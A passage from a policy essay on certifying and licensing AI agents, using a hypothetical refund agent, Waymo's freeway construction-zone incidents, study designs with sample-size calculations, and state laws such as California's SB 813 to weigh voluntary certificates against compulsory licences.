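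The 82% figure is very little evidence about safety on freeways. Waymo had driven few miles on them, so it left freeways out of the human figures. On May 18, 2026, its cars drove into active construction zones on Bay Area freeways, and restrictions and repairs followed. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three more cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. Another seemed to try to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. On November 11, the department barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesman calls the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

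Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country too. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Because the permit distinguishes types of road, the department could act on freeways without affecting city service.

Waymo's permit didn't state an expected crash rate, so there is no forecast to check. Any real prediction has to come from the company's safety case, because the required test miles are too few to supply one. Waymo got its permit under earlier rules, but the 2026 rules require 50,000 miles of driverless testing for a first permit. A car that had injury crashes at the human rate in Waymo's areas would have an 83% chance of completing those miles without one, and a car three times as dangerous would have a 57% chance. Showing with 95% confidence that a car's rate is below the human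 one takes about 800,000 miles without an injury crash.

Waymo's good record on city streets also can't show that the permit separates safe cars from unsafe ones, because there are too few companies to compare. According to a California State Assembly paper, three companies have received permits to deploy cars with no human driver, and one of them, Cruise, later lost both that permit and its driverless testing permit. Companies that couldn't get a permit have no record of carrying the public.

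The California DMV makes applicants list the conditions in which their cars can't operate reliably, and names construction zones as an example. But it became clear only in use that Waymo's cars would keep entering construction zones, even after a round of repairs. So when a developer says that it has fixed the Maria Lopez problem, a certifier should do more than replay the request that went wrong. It should test the agent on dozens of new requests, with different names and with mix-ups that arise in other ways.

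An average crash rate can also hide differences between software versions. Waymo's 271 million miles cover every version it has used, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. The company treats the comparison as a retrospective check and decides separately whether each new version is safe enough to release. An insurer shouldn't assume that the latest version has the same crash rate as the average of the earlier ones.

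### A study that would answer the question

Both driverless-car studies compare permitted cars with human drivers. To learn whether a certificate predicts safety, researchers have to compare agents that did well on the exam with agents that did badly.

Before any agent starts work, the tester would record the agent's score, its result and a forecast of its harmful errors per 1,000 requests, and deposit this record with somebody outside the scheme. Otherwise the tester could adjust the scoring after seeing which agents did harm, and the adjusted scores would appear to predict that harm.

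All the agents, including those that failed certification, would then handle real requests at the same group of shops, where staff would have to approve each payment and email. The researchers would count the errors in what each agent proposed. Including the agents that failed avoids range restriction, which can make a test look less predictive than it is. An agent that failed very badly could work in shadow mode, where its proposals are recorded but not carried out, though its record would then lack customers' replies.

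Each shop would assign requests to agents at random. If developers chose the shops, the best-known developers might get shops with tidy order records, which would make their agents look safer than they are. The study of American hospitalists avoided a similar problem by comparing doctors within the same hospital. Random assignment within each shop is better because it also balances the requests across agents.

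The people judging whether an error is harmful must not know which agent made it or how that agent scored. A judge who knows an agent failed will probably be quicker to see harm in a doubtful refund. Two people should judge each doubtful case separately and also check a random sample of requests that nobody flagged.

The researchers would then check whether agents with higher scores made fewer harmful errors, and whether the forecast error rates were close to the actual ones. If the tester forecast 2 harmful errors per 1,000 requests for a group of agents and they made 9, the score may still rank agents correctly, but an insurer can't use the forecast to set a premium. The researchers should also compare the examination with cheaper predictors, such as the model's score on a general benchmark or the agent's record on its first 500 supervised requests. If those predict harm equally well, there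 is no reason to pay $40,000 for a certificate.

### Agents near the pass mark

Comparing agents just above and just below the pass mark can help show whether the certificate itself affects performance, which is a slightly different question from whether the test predicts it. The test gives little reason to expect a difference between an agent that made six errors in 1,000 requests and one that made seven. If the one that passed then does worse in ordinary use, the certificate may be the cause, perhaps because the shop using the agent stopped checking payments. If that agent does better, the shop may have been more careful about which requests it gave the agent, or the developer may have had more money for repairs.

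This comparison has to happen after the supervised period, when shops treat certified and uncertified agents as they normally would. It only works in a voluntary scheme, because a mandatory one would bar agents below the mark from working unsupervised. The researchers should use each agent's first score. If developers can retake the test, the agents just above the mark will include many whose developers kept trying, and the two groups will no longer be alike. Few agents will score that close to the mark in any one year, so the researchers would probably have to combine results from several years.

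### How many tasks, and how many agents

Suppose the researchers want to tell a group of agents with a harmful-error rate of 0.5% from a group with a rate of 1%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. If all tasks were independent, the number needed in each group would be

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The result is about 4,700 tasks per group, which a busy shop could supply in two days.

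But the outcomes of one agent's tasks aren't independent. If one certified agent and one uncertified agent each handle 4,700 requests, the study can only show which of those two is safer.

The number of agents needed depends on how much they vary within each group. Let c be the standard deviation of the agents' true error rates divided by their average, and let each agent handle m tasks. A standard formula for studies of this kind gives

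agents per group = 1 + n/m + 7.85 × c²(p₁² + p₂²) / (p₁ − p₂)².

With the two rates above, this comes to 1 + 4,670/m + 39.2c².

| Tasks per agent | Agents per group if c = 0.5 | Agents per group if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 41 |

Adding more tasks per agent soon stops reducing the number of agents the study needs. Even with unlimited tasks, it needs 11 agents per group if c is 0.5 and 41 if c is 1. Nobody knows c for refund agents, so a small pilot study should estimate it first.

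Correlating error rates with scores across the whole range takes a similar number of agents to comparing two groups. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 30 agents, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85.

Those agents also have to differ from one another. If 32 agents run on only four models, they may share so many faults that they give little more information than four agents would. The researchers should recruit agents built on as many models as possible and check whether the score still predicts harm among agents that share a model. If it doesn't, the examination may be measuring little more than which model an agent runs on.

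The staff time needed is manageable. Two groups of 16 agents, with 1,000 tasks per agent, make 32,000 tasks to check. At two minutes per check, that is about 1,070 hours, or half a year's work for one person. Finding 32 developers willing to risk a bad result would probably be harder. A certifier could offer free testing in exchange for taking part, or an insurer could make taking part a condition of cover.

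Developers would have to leave their agents unchanged during the study, so it should take weeks rather than months. By the time the results appear, many of the agents will have newer models. A score that predicted harm with one generation of models may not predict it with the next, so the study needs repeating with each generation. Confidence in the examination would build slowly. If it predicted harm in three rounds out of three, a buyer with no other evidence could be 80% confident that it would do so in the fourth, according to Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a method that has worked every time so far.

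## Whether to make the certificate compulsory

A legislature may not want to wait for several rounds of such a study before deciding whether to require certificates for refund agents. It also has options between leaving the market alone and banning every uncertified agent.

| Option | What an uncertified refund agent may do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | Work, once the developer has filed its name, version and scope | Gives no evidence of how the agent behaves |
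| Voluntary certificate | Work for any shop that wants it | Careless shops can ignore it |
| Certificate with insurance or legal benefits | Work, but with dearer insurance or a weaker defence in court | A lenient test protects developers of unsafe agents |
| Certificate for public purchasing | Work for private shops but not for government offices | Doesn't reach agents that governments never buy |
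| Licence | Work only under supervision, or not at all | Keeps out safe agents that fail or whose developers can't pay |

A register is cheap and lets a regulator warn every shop that uses a faulty version. California created a register in September 2026, but CIO Dive reports that it lists AI auditors rather than agents. In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, Bovell proposes licensing any agent that spends money or signs contracts, which would include the refund agent. The licence would mainly tie each agent to a verified person or company that is responsible for it, and a register could do that without an examination.

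Asking for certificates in public purchasing creates demand for them without forcing private buyers to do the same. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), from a working group that included the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, recommends that governments take the lead, because testers won't invest in a scheme until they expect customers.

California first considered a much stronger incentive for certification than the one it adopted. The original bill would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by AI that an approved private body had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025)). Under a later version, courts would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). Under the text the governor signed on September 9, 2026,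 an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)).

The weaker version, without immunity for developers, is better. In the example with 100 refund agents, 6 unsafe agents got certificates and caused nearly two thirds of the certified agents' errors. Immunity would have left the people harmed by those 6 agents with no claim against the developers. It would also have been worth most to developers who expected lawsuits.

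### When economic theory favours compulsion

The economist Hayne Leland gave the classic argument for minimum standards in 1979. Suppose a shop would pay 20 cents a request for a safe refund agent and 5 cents for an unsafe one, but can't tell them apart. If half the agents are safe, it will pay at most 12.5 cents. A developer whose safe agent costs 15 cents a request to run then leaves the market, and only unsafe agents remain. If a law keeps out the unsafe agents, shops will pay up to 20 cents, which is enough to bring the developer back.

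A credible voluntary certificate would also bring them back, since the shop could pay 20 cents for a certified agent and 5 cents for any other. So buyers' ignorance is a reason to make the certificate compulsory only if buyers would ignore a voluntary one, as many home-repair customers seem to ignore licences, or couldn't understand it.

In Carl Shapiro's 1986 model, a licence can also improve quality by forcing workers to train. Trained workers find careful work easier, so they do more of it even when customers can't see the difference. Similarly, a developer that has to build good test requests and log checks to pass can easily rerun them on every later update. But a licence hurts buyers who would have accepted rougher work at a lower price. Voluntary certificates can be wasteful too in Shapiro's model, because workers may train more than the job requires in order to look good.

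The case for making the certificate compulsory is stronger when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. The unsafe agent described earlier handles a million requests a year and saves the shop $250,000, but it makes 18,000 more harmful errors than staff would, at $50 each. If the shop bears only $10 of each error, it gains $70,000 a year while its customers lose $720,000. The shop might buy this agent even if a certifier told it the exact error rate. Making the shop compensate its customers in full would remove the incentive to buy it, but only for errors that customers discover.

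Compensation also can't undo some kinds of harm. A shop can return $80 to the right Maria Lopez, but it can't take back her address once a stranger has seen it. Testing before release is most valuable for preventing this kind of harm.

| Agent | Can the buyer judge it? | Who else might it harm? | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Partly, by auditing its logs | The shop's customers | Wrong payments yes, leaked addresses no |
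| Prescription renewal | Patients mostly can't | Few people besides the patient | Often not |
| Marketing copy | Yes, by reading it | People who believe a false claim | Usually, by correcting it |

An agent that writes marketing copy doesn't need a compulsory certificate. A shop can read an advertisement before publishing it, and laws against false advertising apply whoever wrote it. The case for a compulsory certificate would be stronger if an agent sent thousands of personalised health claims without anybody reading them first.

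Whether to require a certificate for agents that handle refunds depends on what they can access. Compensation, enforced payment limits and random audits can deal with most wrong payments, so a legislature could require a certificate only for agents that can read customers' personal data.

Prescription renewal strongly meets two of the conditions, and a licence for AI to do it would, unusually, let new suppliers in. The law generally reserves prescribing for licensed people, which is why Utah had to waive its rules for Doctronic. A refund licence would remove suppliers, because anyone may already sell software that pays refunds. A bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval, but Penn LDI reports that it hasn't left committee.

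*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states from the Cicero Institute, an American think tank, makes this argument for licensing. It counts long waits and doctor shortages as existing harms. Under the bill, an AI that renews prescriptions for chronic illnesses on its own needs a licence, while one that only advises patients is exempt. The exemption looks risky, because people who consulted chatbots in the British experiment by Bean and colleagues chose the right kind of care less than half the time.

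### What entry would cost

More has been published about how long certification takes than about its price. Fin put the AIUC-1 process at about 4–10 weeks. The certificate lasts a year, with tests at least every three months. The Cicero Institute's bill requires the regulator to charge enough to cover its administrative costs but doesn't set an amount.

A rough estimate therefore has to use invented prices. Suppose the examination and quarterly tests cost $40,000 a year, as in the earlier example. Two extra examinations after model upgrades add $30,000, and the developer's staff time for evidence and questions adds another $30,000. The total is $100,000 a year, regardless of the number of requests.

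| Requests a year | Cost per request, one certificate | Cost per request, ten separate state licences |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| 1 million | 10 cents | $1.00 |
| 100 million | 0.1 cents | 1 cent |

The agent saves the shop 25 cents a request. A developer that could charge the full saving would need 400,000 requests a year to pay for one certificate. Ten separate licences would put even the middle developer out of business but would hardly affect the large one.

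Waiting costs money too. A start-up that spends $50,000 a month would spend about $46,000 in 4 weeks and $115,000 in 10. It can sell to some shops while it waits if the scheme is voluntary, but to none if a licence is required.

Fewer developers wouldn't necessarily mean fewer refunds processed, because the remaining developers can run as many copies of their agents as shops want. A midwife or electrician, by contrast, can serve only so many people. The harm would come from weaker competition and from many shops relying on the same few agents, so that one undetected fault could affect them all.

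Whether compulsion is worth this cost depends heavily on the test. Suppose the 100 refund agents each handle a million requests a year, errors cost $50 on average, and shops would otherwise use all 100 agents. A law that relies on the original test keeps out 24 unsafe agents, which avoids $15.6 million of losses a year, and 3.5 safe ones, which forgoes about $1 million of benefits. After $10 million in certification costs, the law is worth about $4.6 million a year. If gaming lets 70% of unsafe agents pass, the law keeps out only 9, and the result is a net loss of about $5.2 million a year. If most shops would have refused uncertified agents anyway, compulsion has a much smaller effect than either figure suggests.

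### Licensing AI like a profession

Bressman and colleagues want to license clinical AI partly because the rules for medical devices suit narrow tools, such as software that classifies lung growths. Penn LDI explains that one company may build a general model, another may adapt it and a third may add tools, with nobody clearly accountable for the result.

Under the proposal, each hospital would decide which licensed functions an AI may perform there, and could switch it off if its results fell below a set level. While the licence was restricted, the supervising doctor and the hospital would be liable for harm. Liability would shift to the developer as the AI gained more autonomy. This is a good feature because it discourages developers from seeking too much autonomy too soon. The proposed annual benchmark tests are too infrequent for software that changes every month, though the approved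 update plans that the FDA already allows could help.

In a 2025 editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye call the proposal "a clever thought experiment". According to Penn LDI, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter go further and support licensing, particularly for clinical AI that plans and acts without human supervision.

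A medical licence covers a whole profession, which is too broad for an AI agent. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) suggests narrower credentials for particular kinds of AI-assisted work, which are close to task-specific certificates. Its example is aviation, where a pilot needs a separate rating for a type of aircraft.

Misra (2024), in *Licensing AI Agents*, would keep every licensed agent in medicine, law or finance under a licensed human who answers for its decisions. Anyone harmed would have somebody to sue, but a supervisor who has to answer for thousands of decisions a day can't check them all. CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* summarises an opinion piece that would instead put duties such as accuracy testing, record-keeping and liability for foreseeable harm on the organisations that build and deploy the AI. This approach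 is more practical for agents that handle refunds, because there is no licensed profession to supervise them.

### Private testers with government approval

Hadfield has long argued for what she calls regulatory markets, in which government decides the outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies that compete on how they check for them. In the version she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, companies must buy this service from a licensed body. The attraction is that government does not have to write technical rules that soon go out of date.

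California's SB 813 provides for approved testers but doesn't require developers to use them. The law takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, and a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for choosing "independent verification organizations". Developers may still pay their own verifiers, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law's audits cover the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a verifier could complete one without counting an agent's errors, such as wrong refunds.

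Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot in May 2026. Fathom, which promotes such schemes, reports that companies that pass will be able to use the result as evidence in private lawsuits. Virginia has ordered a study, and an Ohio bill would license verifiers.

Illinois has made audits compulsory only for the largest AI companies. The threshold is $500 million in revenue (Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The audits begin in January 2028, and violations of the law can bring fines of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would also set different duties for developers of different sizes (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national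 rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

None of these state laws requires anyone to test a particular agent on a particular job. A company's size is a poor guide to the danger of a task-specific agent, since a ten-person company could build one that renews prescriptions for blood thinners. A certification scheme for agents should base its requirements on the number of tasks and the worst harm each could cause.

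### Who writes the requirements, and who gains

Leland warned that a profession that sets its own entry standard tends to set it too high. The cost table shows why a large AI developer might do the same. Suppose stricter requirements add $100,000 a year to each developer's costs but drive out a smaller rival. If the large developer can then charge 1 cent more for each of its 100 million requests a year, it takes in an extra $1 million and ends up $900,000 a year better off.

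California's law puts engineers from competing AI companies alongside AI safety experts in the working groups that help develop the criteria. The engineers' knowledge is useful, and rivals can point out a rule that favours one company. But established companies can also agree on rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Buyers, insurers and small developers should therefore have votes, and anyone who proposes a requirement should have to name the harm it prevents and estimate what the requirement would cost.

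The Cicero Institute's bill aims to prevent protectionism by health professions, but not by large AI companies that might want to keep out small ones. According to its summary, any rule that restricts what AI may do would need a two-thirds vote, so that doctors can't easily protect their own jobs. The bill's text gives the head of the state's licensing division final authority over licences, and the board only advises.

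Some AI companies want compulsory rules. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports one example, and GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* describes health AI companies lobbying for a single national licence. This isn't good evidence that they are trying to keep out newcomers, because the FRONTIER Act concentrates on the largest developers and a national licence would spare small companies the cost of ten state licences.

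History supports critics who expect the failures of human licensing to recur, since professional associations helped bring in many of those licences. *SB 813* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records more immediate objections from business groups. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that a proposed seven-member commission could know enough to judge standards in health care, finance, transport and every other field. The final law dropped the commission. TechNet, a technology trade group, warned of conflicting rules in different states. Although both groups' members would bear much of the cost of regulation, their objections are sound.

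The same groups had earlier called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". If a new law required certificates for 1,000 agents and three testers could each examine 50 a year, the last developer would wait more than six years. Certificates should therefore become compulsory only once a scheme has enough competent testers.

### Limiting the damage

If several testers competed, one tester's mistakes wouldn't close the whole market, provided that developers couldn't choose the easiest one. The scheme could publish how many agents each tester passed and how many harmful errors those agents later made per 1,000 tasks. A lottery could then assign agents to testers, with more going to those whose forecasts proved accurate.

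States also need to recognise one another's tests, which the evaluation of Connecticut's pilot will cover. If states accept each other's certificates outright, developers will go to the most lenient state. States could instead share the test records and apply their own limits, and the developer would still pay for only one test. An agent with 1.5 harmful errors per 1,000 test requests might then pass in a state that allows 2 and fail in one that allows 1.

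Uncertified agents should be able to start work under supervision. The Cicero Institute proposes a two-year provisional licence, with a decision within 90 days of a complete application. For refunds, a limit on the number of requests would be safer than a limit on time, because a busy agent could handle two million requests in two years. Staff could approve an agent's first 1,000 refunds in about 33 hours, at a cost of about $670 if they earn $20 an hour. A thousand requests are far too few to reveal rare harm, so the agent should also start with a low payment limit and access to one customer's record at a time. The supervised period would still give a small developer a track record to show buyers.

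Supervised entry would also provide data on agents that failed the examination, which a legislature needs to find out whether the certificate predicts safe performance. The law could expire after four years unless an independent study shows that it does. The legislature should fix the required result in advance, for example that agents in the top half of scores make at least a third fewer harmful errors than those in the bottom half. Connecticut has arranged for a university institute to recommend whether to make its pilot permanent, but the pilot would need a comparison of this kind to show whether verified systems are safer. States have rarely repealed licences, and an expiry date would give the companies that benefit from the licence a reason to pay for the study.
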